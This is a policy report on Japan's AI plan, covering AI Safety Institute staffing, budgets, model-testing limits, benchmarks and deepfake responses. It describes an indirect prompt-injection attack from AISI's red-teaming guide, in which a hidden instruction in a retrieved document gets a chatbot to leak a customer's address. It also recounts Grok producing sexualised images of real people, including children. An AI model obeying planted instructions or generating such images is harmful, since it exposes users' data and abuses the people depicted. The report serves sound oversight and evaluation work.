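The second plan also promises to expand public consultation services, where people harmed by AI can get advice, and to help companies set up their own complaints procedures. The Liberal Democratic Party had proposed both in May. The consultation services could give officials early evidence for Article 16 inquiries if staff pass on what they hear. Advice alone would not compensate victims or force a company to respond.

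Under the second plan, ministries are also to have rules for introducing AI agents into their own work. The Cabinet Office is to lead work on what officials should watch for when they use AI, to protect citizens' rights and keep decisions fair and transparent. This would make the first plan's promise about the grounds for decisions more concrete. An agent may take many small steps to reach a result, so a ministry would need a record of them to explain the outcome. The second plan sets no deadline for these rules or for the consultation services, and it is unclear whether work on either has started.

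## How far does the plan enlarge the AI Safety Institute?

In the plan, the government promises to double AISI's staff, which was about 30 people when the Cabinet adopted the plan. Three months later, AISI still had about 30. By then the government had set aside far more money for AISI, but in a one-off budget, and officials didn't expect to reach 60 people until the fiscal year ending in March 2027.

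### What the plan promises

According to the Cabinet Office's Japanese text, the government will "immediately" increase AISI's staff to about twice the current level, using the size of the UK institute as a benchmark. A footnote lists the UK institute as having about 200 people or more in September 2025 and an initial budget of £100 million, or roughly ¥20 billion.

The plan doesn't state how many staff AISI has now. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) put the number at roughly 30, so doubling it would bring the total to about 60, or 30% of the UK benchmark. The plan commits the government to doubling the staff, but not to matching the UK institute. The Cabinet Office's (内閣府) *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), dated 7 April, lists a target of 300 people for the UK institute, which would raise the benchmark.

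The £100 million is a poor measure of yearly spending because it was the UK institute's initial funding, and the footnote doesn't say how many years it had to cover. Japan could match that sum once and still be unable to pay 200 salaries a few years later.

### A late addition

The full draft that Japan's Cabinet Office had made public by early December already called for "fundamentally" strengthening AISI, but it gave no staffing figure and no British benchmark. The version that Asia News Network reported on 12 December included the doubling, and the text that the Headquarters approved on 19 December contains both the figure and the benchmark.

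That version had gone to a meeting of the Liberal Democratic Party's digital policy body two days before the report. On 19 December, a subcommittee of the same body formally asked for 60 staff. Pressure from the party could therefore plausibly explain the change, but the drafts don't show who proposed it.

The doubling of AISI's staff is the plan's only numerical target. Some people at an expert panel meeting had asked for targets on how many citizens use AI and how much the public and private sectors invest in it. The government rejected these as premature, according to Asia News Network. AISI's headcount is easier to promise, since it depends mostly on the government's own hiring and anyone can check the result.

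### What the governing party asked for

The Liberal Democratic Party's urgent proposal of 19 December called for AISI to reach 60 people quickly by using the supplementary budget, an addition to the year's spending that the Diet passes partway through the year. It also called for changes to AISI's hiring, pay and funding that would last beyond that budget.

At the Headquarters' meeting the same day, Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, on a par with the UK institute. The plan they approved there kept the smaller figure.

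The Cabinet Office replied to the party in early 2026 in *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, and its April paper gave more detail. The table shows the government's progress by then.

| Party's request | Government's position by April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expand AISI from 30 to 60 people | Adopted as a target, with recruitment under way |
| Secondments from every ministry, and several from those in digital policy | Partly adopted: officials sought 13 people from selected ministries |
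| Pay above civil-service scales | Accepted as an aim; pay rules to be adjusted |
| Cabinet Office as joint supervisor of AISI | Under study; requires a change in the law |
| Stable operating grants from the Cabinet Office and the industry ministry | Under study |

The government moved furthest on the requests that it could meet without new legislation or permanent funding.

#### Secondments

The Cabinet Office began asking ministries for staff in mid-February. It wanted the 13 to arrive between April and July 2026 and stay for one or two years. They would mostly be junior or mid-ranking officials, with the following jobs:

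- Five would work on safety guidelines for fields such as health care and finance, on data quality and on certification.
- Three would run the organisation, including its accounts, contracts and personnel.
- Three would work on AI security and national security.
- One would deal with AI safety bodies abroad.
- One would survey how people use AI, including improper uses.

These people would be useful to an office that has to coordinate with much of the government. But if they count towards the 60, they would fill nearly half of the new posts, leaving about 16 for researchers and engineers hired from outside. Their short terms are also a weakness, because an official who arrives without a technical background may leave soon after learning the work. The ministries would, however, get back someone who understands AI safety, which was one of the party's aims.

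#### Pay

The party asked for AISI to be able to hire experts from Japan and abroad on its own authority, at flexible salaries above those of civil servants. In response, the industry ministry and the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which hosts AISI, were to adjust their pay scales and rules.

Recruitment was still difficult at the end of March. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) said this was because AI specialists are scarce everywhere and because of limits on civil servants' terms. Of the party's requests, higher pay probably matters most for technical testing, because the people who can probe frontier models can also work for the companies that build them. The UK institute has hired university professors and former Google and OpenAI staff, according to the Cabinet Office.

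#### Supervision and funding

AISI's chain of command is complicated. The Cabinet Office leads AI policy but lists the industry ministry and the Digital Agency as AISI's supervisors. Thirteen government bodies and five public research organisations also take part in its work. AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" and reports that it struggles to act quickly because its members have different rules on handling information and it has many layers of governance. The UK's AI Security Institute has a simpler structure because it is a directorate of the science ministry, according to its website.

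Joint supervision would give the Cabinet Office formal responsibility for a body on which its own policy depends, and could make funding more regular. In April the Cabinet Office wanted the government to examine both joint supervision and stable funding by about the end of spring, but it committed the government only to considering them in a separate paper that month on revising the plan. Another supervisor would not necessarily make AISI faster unless the existing ones gave up some of their authority.

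### Where the money comes from

The government set aside ¥8.8 billion in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget to strengthen AISI. This was about 23 times the equivalent sum a year earlier, which the Cabinet Office puts at ¥380 million. It equals about 44% of the initial budget of the UK institute, Japan's benchmark, while AISI had about 15% as many staff as the UK institute.

Besides AISI's payroll, the ¥8.8 billion covers test facilities, computing power, evaluation methods and guidelines. Part of it pays the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public research body, to study the safety of robots that work alongside people. An industry ministry project plan for robotics also includes strengthening AISI's organisation.

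The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry described another of the projects in 経済産業省's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). The document, published in January, calls AISI's staffing and budget weak and sets out how the money reaches it:

1. The Cabinet Office transfers the money to the industry ministry. It planned to do this on 30 January 2026.
2. The ministry passes it to the Information-technology Promotion Agency as an operating grant.
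3. The agency, through AISI, hires companies to do studies and to build tools and datasets.

The project's targets are one guide, one tool for assessing the risks of new AI systems, three datasets, one evaluation program and a certification scheme, and none of them concerns staff. The project's wider goal is to raise private investment in AI, on the reasoning that companies will spend more if they can check that AI is safe.

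Contracting work out lets AISI do more before it hires more people, which makes sense because recruitment is slow. But AISI still needs its own experts to decide what work to order and judge whether a contractor's tests are sound. If most of the technical knowledge stays with the contractors, AISI could struggle to assess a new model by itself, even with a much larger budget.

The regular budget is much smaller. In fiscal 2025, it provided ¥600 million for AI safety and security as a whole, with AISI as the central body, according to the government's budget summary. For fiscal 2026, the Cabinet Office requested ¥680 million for a new item, mainly for AISI and related bodies to support the secure use of AI agents.

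The final AI budget for fiscal 2026 was ¥502.7 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. Nearly all of it went to developing and using AI, leaving about ¥3 billion in identifiable spending for governance and for adapting society to AI. AISI's one-off allocation was therefore almost three times the regular budget for those two policies combined.

A one-off sum works well for buying computers or building a dataset, but it is a poor basis for a permanent staff, because an institute that doesn't know its budget in two years' time will struggle to offer researchers long-term posts. The party's request for stable operating grants may therefore matter more than the size of the supplementary budget.

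### How many people AISI has

AISI's headcount hardly changed in the first months of the plan. The Cabinet Office put it at 31 in April 2026, and AISI's own report gives a figure of about 30 as of March.

Even these figures overstate the staff available each day. The Cabinet Office's 31 includes people who also hold posts at the Information-technology Promotion Agency or at RIKEN, a national research institute, and AISI's figure includes part-time staff. Neither count separates full-time employees from the rest. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also listed as a senior executive and group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings.

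The plan calls only for about twice the "personnel", so AISI could meet the target by adding either thirty full-time researchers or thirty more people whose main jobs are elsewhere. The full-time researchers would far more than double its capacity to test models, while the others would add much less.

The Cabinet Office's April roadmap plans for AISI to grow to 60 people in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and to 100 by fiscal 2028. The increase to 60, which was meant to happen "immediately", could therefore take about 15 months from the Cabinet's decision. Some delay was unavoidable, because the supplementary money was not due to leave the Cabinet Office until the end of January and specialists take time to recruit. But the request for secondments, which needed no new pay rules, was also not made until mid-February.

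The same paper quotes Takaichi's figure of 200 people, but the roadmap does not include it. If AISI keeps to the schedule, it will have 100 people in fiscal 2028, half of Takaichi's figure and a third of the UK institute's own target of 300.

In the second plan, the government promises to recruit more technical staff for AISI but gives no number. The promise to double the staff lapsed with the first plan, so the roadmap is a better guide to what officials intend. It is unclear how much AISI's headcount had risen by late 2026.

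### Would 60 people be enough?

An AISI of 60 people would not be small compared with some of its other counterparts. The table gives the figures that the Cabinet Office and AISI used in spring 2026. The Cabinet Office's American figures date from 2024, which may explain why they differ from AISI's.

| Body | Staff according to the Cabinet Office | Staff according to AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AISI | 31, including concurrent posts | About 30, including part-time staff |
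| UK institute | About 200 or more, with a target of 300 | About 200 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About 30, with a target of 80 | About 60 |
| EU AI Office | Not included | About 60 |

Doubling the institute's staff would bring Japan level with the United States and the EU, according to AISI's figures. The Cabinet Office counts only 90 specialists among the UK institute's staff, so a Japanese institute of 60 people, mainly researchers, would be closer to the UK's in specialists than in total staff.

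AISI can also draw on its five partner organisations, which include RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics, so Japan has more people working on AI safety than AISI employs. But the Cabinet Office conceded in April that AISI had not been able to direct these organisations' work and had only used their results. It also said AISI had relied on publishing guides for companies instead of testing models itself because it was short of staff and money.

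The working group that advised on revising the plan discussed AISI's resources in February and March 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, some members hoped that AISI would ease the public's worries about AI, but there was concern about how much it could do with its current resources. One comment was that talking to the public properly would require working with universities, and that AISI would have to weigh this against its other tasks. Another suggested that the Cabinet Office's AI office take over the job if AISI couldn't manage it.

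The group also doubted that growth alone would solve the problem. Even with more resources, AISI would need to decide what it could finish by when. Members disagreed about its scope. One view was that its role in national security was still open to debate and should probably be limited to technical support. Another favoured bringing work for the public, companies and the government together in AISI because there were too few experts to spread around.

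The April proposals gave AISI more to do, including developing new guidelines and tests for several industries, evaluating frontier models, collecting information on AI incidents, providing technical help with Article 16 inquiries and training for emerging economies. Most of this work is worthwhile, but much of it has little to do with the most dangerous models. If the new staff are divided evenly among these tasks, AISI could double in size and still have only a few people who can test frontier AI.

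## What can the AI Safety Institute test, and what follows from its results?

AISI can test models that are already on the market, and it gives companies methods for testing their own products. But it has no power to make a developer hand over a model before release or to delay the release. By autumn 2026 it had mostly published guides and tools, though it had also scored at least two named models on how well they could develop code for cyberattacks.

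### What the plan asks for

The plan puts AISI at the core of a system for evaluating AI models and their "broader appropriateness" and for carrying out security measures. It also includes shared platforms and testbeds. It does not specify which models AISI should test, at what stage, or what result would count as a failure.

"Broader appropriateness" is a smaller extension than it sounds, because the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) already defines safety broadly. In its annual report, AISI includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency in the term, and counts psychological and economic harm among the risks. Under this definition, a recruitment tool that marks women down and a model that helps a criminal write malware are both safety problems, but they need very different tests. Evaluators would compare the recruitment tool's scores for similar men and women, while they would need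 security specialists to judge whether the malware works.

The plan also gives AISI the task of testing models, which the institute's own description of its job barely covers. Slides from July 2026 by J-AISI (2026), as the institute abbreviates its name, list its three roles as supporting the government, acting as a hub for AI safety in Japan and helping to build international consensus. The first role consists of investigating AI safety, examining evaluation methods and creating standards, and its description doesn't mention running tests on models. AISI seems to be adapting, though. In March 2026 its secretariat had six teams, none named after evaluation, while the July slides show three, including one called "Evaluation & Research".

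One candidate for a shared platform comes from outside AISI. On 14 October 2026 the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, one of AISI's five partner organisations, announced a joint project with the AI developer Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026), their platform automatically puts borderline questions to a generative AI system and keeps checking it over time. The partners aim to have it running in the fiscal year that starts in April 2027. New questions have an advantage over a fixed exam because developers can't train a model on them in advance.

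### Guides and tools for companies

AISI's two main guides are for companies that develop or provide AI systems. The first lists what to look for in a safety evaluation. AISI revised it in March 2025 to cover multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

The second guide covers red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. AISI published it in September 2024 and added a detailed example in March 2025. The example is a prototype that looks up outside documents before it answers, a common design for company chatbots. Testers first write risk scenarios, which describe the harm to avoid, and then attack scenarios, which describe how someone might cause it. They then carry out the attacks and report the results.

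For a customer service chatbot, the risk scenario might be that one customer obtains another's address. An attack scenario could be to hide an instruction in a document that the chatbot is likely to retrieve. This is more useful than asking the chatbot directly for private data, because a real attacker would also look for an indirect route. But the guide's example deals with text, so a company whose product accepts images or speech has to work out further attacks itself.

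Many companies lack the expertise to turn such guides into tests. In September 2025, AISI therefore released a free evaluation tool with datasets and source code, so that companies can adapt it to their own products. The next month, about ten companies joined a task force to say how well the tool fitted their needs, and AISI planned to use their comments to improve it from fiscal 2026.

The tool makes basic testing cheaper, which may help small developers most. However, a company that runs it on its own product also chooses the settings and doesn't have to show AISI the results, so AISI can't tell how safe Japanese products are just from the tool's release.

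Another AISI guide, from January 2026, covers what to do when testing has missed something. It assumes AI incidents will happen and focuses on limiting the damage, taking into account everyone in the supply chain.

### Japanese benchmarks and work by sector

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that lets evaluators compare models. AISI started a project to build safety benchmarks with other Japanese organisations in October 2025, and it now runs one under the name JAI-Trust. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*, nearly 500 people attended an event on JAI-Trust in May 2026, in person or online. Eight groups presented their work there:

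- Bias
- Risks from conversations with AI
- Dis/misinformation
- Risks that depend on the field of use
- Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards
- Leaks of information
- AI agents
- Security

The project deals with generative AI as people use it in Japan. It could detect a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Japanese. The group on bias also does some of the work on discrimination that the plan assigned to no ministry. None of the eight groups is dedicated to biological weapons or loss of human control, although the groups on agents and security could cover parts of these subjects.

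AISI set up a working group for its sector work in March 2025, and more than 30 organisations, mostly from the private sector, have joined. The group began with healthcare and robotics, along with two subjects that matter in every sector, data quality and conformity assessment. Each subgroup chooses real uses of AI, tries out evaluations on them and reports what it has learned. In October 2026 AISI published a new vision paper that adds education and geographic AI. AISI's concerns about AI in schools include emotional dependence and "metacognitive laziness", roughly the habit of relying on AI to monitor one's own thinking.

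Testing by sector makes sense because the same error can be harmless in one sector and dangerous in another. A model that sometimes confuses two numbers may be good enough for drafting a newsletter but not for suggesting a dose of medicine. With robots, evaluators also have to consider the machine's speed and strength and how people nearby react to it, none of which a general test of a language model would cover.

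Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, service or organisation meets a set standard. J-AISI's *2025年度 適合性評価SWG 活動報告書の公開* uses teams of people and AI as an example and discusses how to assess the AI system, the organisation running it and the interaction between the people and the AI. J-AISI hopes this work will contribute to third-party certification. A certificate could influence companies more than a guide does, because a hospital or bank can require one before buying. But certifying that a company manages AI well would not show whether the model it uses can help someone plan an attack.

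### What AISI has published on particular models

AISI has published at least one evaluation of models' offensive cyber capabilities. It measured their ability to develop exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a weakness in software. 春夏冬 gives average scores out of 16 of 2.80 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. AISI judged GLM-5.2's ability to be "limited".

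This kind of test is useful for a government. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so officials need to know early what the model can do. AISI also didn't need anyone's permission to test the model.

The average is harder to interpret. A score of 2.80 could mean the model made a little progress on every attempt, or that it usually made none and occasionally did very well. The second case would worry a defender more, because an attacker can try many times and needs only one exploit that works. The score also depends on the instructions and tools the testers gave the model. Someone with better tools might get better results from the same model, and a newer model could soon make the score out of date.

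### Joint tests and the international network

AISI has also run joint tests with institutes abroad. Japan belongs to a ten-member network with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK coordinates it.

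In a joint exercise, several institutes evaluate the same model and compare their results. The members published reports on their second and third exercises in July 2025. The second tested models across languages, with the stated aim of improving evaluation methods. If two institutes get different results from the same model, the cause may be the translation, the scoring or the model itself, and they have to find out which before they can trust a ranking. These exercises are therefore better evidence about the tests than about whether a model is safe to release.

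AISI also takes part in a red-teaming challenge in Singapore. In January 2026 it brought private Japanese security companies, which gave them practice they could use in Japan.

The network has moved slowly towards common methods. In February 2026 its members published a paper on points of agreement and open problems in evaluation. They agreed, for example, that an evaluation should have a clear purpose. When they met again in Seoul in July, they discussed the difficulty of evaluating AI agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). By then they had finished their first guidance document on best practice. Common methods would help a small institute like Japan's, because it could rely on results from abroad without repeating every test. But the network's guidance does not give AISI access to any company's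 model.

AISI held its first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart on 8 and 9 October 2026. 春夏冬 reports that, according to AISI's notice, 30 researchers, engineers and others from the two institutes attended. On the first day, the South Korean side presented its policy research and model evaluations, and the Japanese side its work on healthcare, robotics, conformity assessment and data. On the second, more technical day, the Japanese side explained JAI-Trust, the South Korean side introduced its red teaming of multimodal models, and both discussed how to take language and culture into account.

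The two institutes have good reason to cooperate because both need tests for languages that American developers may check less thoroughly than English. The Korean work on images and sound also covers an area where AISI's red-teaming guide has little detail. However, AISI announced no signed agreement, joint test or date for another meeting. It said the purpose was to build a basis for continued exchange.

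### What a clean result can and can't show

Even if a model refuses all 300 dangerous requests that AISI puts to it, it could still comply with about 1% of such requests in general.

If the model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.0099, so a model that fails 1% of the time would still pass the whole test about one time in 20. If evaluators see no failures, they can rule out failure rates above roughly 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower rates.

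Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the use. At that rate, a service that received a million similar requests a day could fail 10,000 times daily. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, evaluators would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for 0.01%, about 30,000. Automated tools make it practical to run that many trials with short text prompts. It is much harder when each trial is a long task for an agent, or involves a robot moving around a real room.

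The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the requests the model will receive. If all 300 are in formal Japanese, they don't test how the model handles slang, images or a request split into ten innocent-looking questions. Three hundred rewordings of one question are not independent trials. Attackers make this worse by looking for the kinds of prompts that testers left out.

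AISI needs red teaming as well as benchmarks because a benchmark can estimate how often a model fails on a known kind of request, while a skilled red team may find a kind that nobody had thought of. One successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but the model may still have weaknesses if every attack fails.

### The plan to test frontier AI

In April 2026 the Cabinet Office of Japan set out a draft direction for AISI, based on a working group's discussions that spring. It has four activities:

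1. Build yardsticks for AI. AISI would write guidelines for agents and physical AI, develop benchmarks for fields such as finance and education, and help to create international standards and third-party certification.
2. Gain its own ability to evaluate. AISI would assess whether someone could misuse a new model with serious consequences, and build a proper environment for third-party tests.
3. Gather, analyse and provide information. AISI would collect reports of incidents, especially in fields such as power grids and transport where a malfunction could do great damage, and advise ministries on the technical side.
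4. Lead international coordination. AISI would work more closely with the network and help emerging economies to build up their own expertise.

The first and fourth activities mostly continue what AISI was already doing. The second would change AISI's work the most, because AISI had mostly relied on guides. This activity includes evaluating frontier AI, starting with new products from companies that have signed cooperation agreements. AISI would begin with language models and move on to agents and physical AI.

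The plan for these tests was still tentative. The April draft doesn't list the tests, give a starting date, or specify whether a "new product" means a model before or after its release. AISI's own report from a few days earlier is more cautious. It concludes that Japan "also needs to explore" working with companies to evaluate models, as the British and American institutes do.

In July, the second plan made it government policy to evaluate frontier AI. The Cabinet Office's English version also adds traceability, technical controls and information sharing in a crisis to the capabilities AISI should help build. But it doesn't mention the cooperation agreements there, so it leaves open how AISI would get the models.

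### Who gives AISI access to models?

Two frontier developers have signed cooperation agreements with AISI. Anthropic signed first, on 29 October 2025, almost two months before the Cabinet adopted the plan. According to J-AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), the two sides agreed to exchange information and best practice on how companies evaluate the capabilities, limits and risks of their models. OpenAI followed on 29 May 2026, agreeing to explore cooperation with AISI on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity and to exchange views on safety in different industries, according to J-AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026).

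AISI describes the agreements as being about methods and mentions no promise of access to unreleased models. The agreement with OpenAI only aims to find ways to cooperate. A young institute still benefits from talking to the people who test frontier models inside a company, but those people could explain their methods in detail without letting AISI try them on the company's next model.

There appears to be no public record of AISI testing a model before its release. The institute's list of international activities from November 2024 to October 2026, which 春夏冬 reproduces, contains the two agreements, joint exercises, conferences and the Korean workshop, but no such test. AISI could have tested a model privately, though a government that wants to reassure the public would have good reason to announce the test.

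Claude Mythos illustrates the problem. Anthropic at first gave only a limited number of organisations access to this model because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. In May 2026 Anthropic executive Michael Sellitto met Masaaki Taira, who heads the Liberal Democratic Party's cybersecurity strategy headquarters. According to Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* (2026), Sellitto said he hoped to cooperate fully with Japan's measures against cyberattacks. Anthropic had signed its agreement with AISI more than six months earlier, which suggests that cooperation over its most sensitive model was negotiated separately.

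The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, tested an early version of the same model and published its findings. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system to find hidden text, and greater improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. The institute had tracked such abilities since 2023, so it could judge whether the new model was a real advance. Japan's AISI would need several years of comparable tests to do the same.

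The Liberal Democratic Party wants AISI to eventually carry out commissioned tests of models before release. This would be a sensible goal because testing before release gives the developer time to fix a problem and the government time to warn the operators of vulnerable systems. Fees for the tests could also give AISI steadier income, but if the developer is the customer, AISI would have to protect its freedom to report bad results.

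British experience suggests that even a large, respected institute can't take access to models for granted. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not let the UK institute test new models. It would have been Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* reports that Britain's AI minister addressed reports of White House restrictions on the country's access and confirmed that Britain would keep early access for safety testing.

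In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute explained in October that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers either, and that it wanted to contribute to common standards. Its advantage over AISI therefore comes mostly from expertise and relationships. More staff would help Japan with expertise. For access, Japan also depends on American companies and, judging by the British case, possibly on the American government.

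Developers may be more willing to share models and findings with an institute that can keep them secret. The April draft proposes using Japan's security clearance system to control sensitive information. This measure could matter as much as new computers because AISI's members have different rules.

### Where a result goes

AISI reports its plans and results to a council of ministries led by the Cabinet Office. The council sets the government's policy on AI safety, while a steering committee chaired by AISI's director oversees the projects. The ministries therefore decide what to do if a test result is alarming.

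Unlike the UK, Japan separates policy decisions from technical ones. The people who run a test therefore have less reason to shape the result to suit a policy. But the separation also adds a step between the specialists who understand a finding and the officials who can act on it, which could cause a harmful delay in an emergency.

The Cabinet Office could use AISI's findings in an Article 16 inquiry and then advise the developer to fix the problem. Under the April draft, AISI would also pass on technical information to keep high-risk AI products from reaching the market. This is only a duty to inform, so the company could still release the product. A ministry could intervene only if another law allowed it to, for instance because the product counted as a medical device.

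Publishing results might have more effect than advising developers privately. Customers could delay buying a model with a poor score, and journalists would ask the developer to explain the score. But describing a weakness in detail can help attackers, and a company that volunteered its model for testing may not do so again if it dislikes the report. AISI would have to decide how much to publish before it knew the results, because developers could otherwise press it to keep only the bad ones secret.

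One comment in the spring working group was that the state should tell people accurately where the risks are and leave the judgement to users. That is reasonable for someone choosing a writing assistant, but it works less well for a model that helps criminals attack a hospital, because the patients never chose to use it.

The first plan links testing to action, but only the Japanese text makes this clear. In that text, the government is to assess AI's risks and take the necessary measures partly in light of AISI's evaluations. The English translation lists evaluating models, understanding risks and taking measures, but doesn't state that the evaluations should inform the other two. Neither version explains how the government would use the evaluations.

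The second plan promises a mechanism for feeding evaluation results into systems, guidelines and improvements in the ministries' own work. Suppose AISI found that several popular models leaked personal data when users asked in a certain way in Japanese. The Digital Agency could change the settings of the government's own AI platform, and the communications and industry ministries could add a precaution to the AI Business Guidelines. Part of this mechanism already exists, because AISI and the industry ministry jointly run the study group that updates those guidelines.

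The new mechanism would be stronger if ministries had to respond to a serious finding by a deadline or explain why they had not acted. The second plan has no such requirement and sets no level of risk at which ministries must step in. The amendment to the Act that officials outlined in November 2026 could have a larger effect, because a poor test result might then support an order backed by penalties, though AISI would still need to get access to the model in time to test it.

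## What does the plan do about deepfakes and misinformation?

In the plan, the government promises to investigate deepfakes and to support technology for recognising AI-generated content. The plan proposes no new criminal offence, no duty to label AI-generated images and no rule for taking them down. The first major case came within a month, when people were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. The Cabinet Office asked for improvements, but it doesn't appear to have announced formal guidance or a final result.

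### Two measures for two kinds of harm

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI to appear genuine. Under the first measure, the Cabinet Office is to hold Article 16 inquiries into deepfakes, other malicious uses of AI and their effects on people's lives. It is then to respond "appropriately", which under Article 16 mostly means giving guidance and advice.

The second measure concerns false information made with generative AI. The communications ministry will lead the education and industry ministries in supporting technology that identifies AI-generated content or controls what AI produces. The Cabinet Office also expects this work to make Japan better at evaluating AI. For example, a tool that recognises forged photographs could help AISI measure how often a model's forgeries would pass as real.

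Identification helps most when the harm comes from deception. If a forged video shows a candidate withdrawing from an election, a reliable label could undo much of the damage. A label does far less for a woman whose classmates have put her face on a naked body, because they may already know the picture is fake. She needs someone to stop the tool from making the image, or to remove it and punish whoever shared it. The only hint of such protections is the phrase "control functions" in the second measure.

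### Which laws already apply

The government intended to rely mainly on existing laws against deepfakes, rather than on the Act. On 27 May 2025, the day before the Act passed, Toshiko Takeya of the Komeito party asked in an upper house committee whether the bill could help prevent AI-generated child pornography and private sexual images. According to 国会まるごとナビ's *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, a page on a site that indexes Diet debates, the minister, Minoru Kiuchi, answered that officials would apply existing laws first. He said they would use Article 16 for cases that those laws could not easily handle and that threatened people's rights.

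The main existing laws are these:

- Defamation law covers a forged image or video that publicly damages someone's reputation.
- Obscenity law covers the distribution of obscene images, whatever tool produced them. It protects public morals more than the person in the picture.
- Laws on child pornography and on "revenge pornography", the sharing of private sexual images without consent, cover some sexual deepfakes. They fit less well when no camera ever recorded the scene.
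- Election law prohibits false statements about a candidate that aim to stop the candidate from winning.
- The Information Distribution Platform Act, in force since April 2025, sets duties for large online platforms on handling requests to remove posts that violate people's rights. They must also publish a yearly account of what they did.

These laws apply whether or not someone used AI, which helps prosecutors because they don't have to prove how an image was made. But most of the laws apply only after someone has made or shared the image, and they target that person or the platform that hosts it. They often don't cover the company that supplied the image generator.

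### How much harm is there in Japan?

The best official evidence is a 2025 study by Japan's Cabinet Office, carried out under Article 16 without waiting for the Headquarters to be set up. It covered sexual deepfakes and, separately, the use of AI in hiring and staff appraisals.

Officials first checked about 50 web apps that reportedly could make sexual deepfakes. Only a few still could. The others had broken their cloud hosts' terms of service, so the hosts had suspended them or told them to disable the function. The remaining apps easily produced photorealistic images and videos.

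Downloadable software is harder to deal with because no cloud company can switch it off once it is on someone's computer. Officials found at least 10,000 programs for generating images or videos and confirmed that some could make sexual deepfakes. Installing one takes more effort than using a website, but instructions circulate online, and officials concluded that even middle and high school pupils could follow them.

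The study also drew on information from a non-profit organisation that supports victims of digital sexual abuse. The organisation reported that the victims had shifted from celebrities to ordinary people and that it was learning of more cases. The number of cases rose in March and April, probably because people misused school graduation albums, which contain a portrait of every pupil in the year.

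These findings show a trend but not the number of victims. The images mostly spread in closed online groups, and the Cabinet Office conceded that its findings were probably incomplete. A count of police cases would also be incomplete, because victims can't report images they don't know exist.

The study suggests that cloud companies had done more to shut down the web apps than any government measure had. The plan could have built on this by asking ministries to work with hosting companies, app stores and payment services, but it did not.

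There is less official evidence on political misinformation. In February 2026 the Japan Times reported that generative AI was taking fake election news in Japan "to new levels", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* (2026). Two months later Shinichi Yamaguchi, an Expert Panel member who studies online information, told the panel that AI-generated fakes were increasing rapidly and that people needed better media literacy. The Cabinet Office's minutes don't give a figure for the increase.

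### What happened with Grok

Grok, which is built into Musk's social media platform X, lets people alter a photograph by typing an instruction. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs or put them in revealing clothes.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). It based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images. Only about 100 images in the sample would have been sexualised images of children, so that figure could be off by about 20% either way through chance alone. The figures are worldwide, with no separate count for Japan, where tens of millions of people reportedly use X.

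#### What Japan asked for

On 16 January 2026 Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, announced that the Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements. Officials also wanted X to report how it planned to address the problem, and they might issue guidance under the Act if nothing improved, according to Bernama's *JAPAN CALLS ON X TO TAKE MEASURES AGAINST AI-GENERATED SEXUALISED IMAGES* (2026). X had not yet replied. Onoda said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026).

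News agencies called this a probe, but it began with a request. Officials left formal guidance as a later option, though that would not have bound the company either. Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026) also noted this limit and reported that policymakers were discussing user education and a requirement for AI services to show when someone had altered an image. Such a requirement would have gone further than the plan.

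#### What the company did

xAI announced late on 14 January that it had made changes to stop users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). The research group AI Forensics measured a clear effect on X. In AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), about half of the images in a sample from late December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%.

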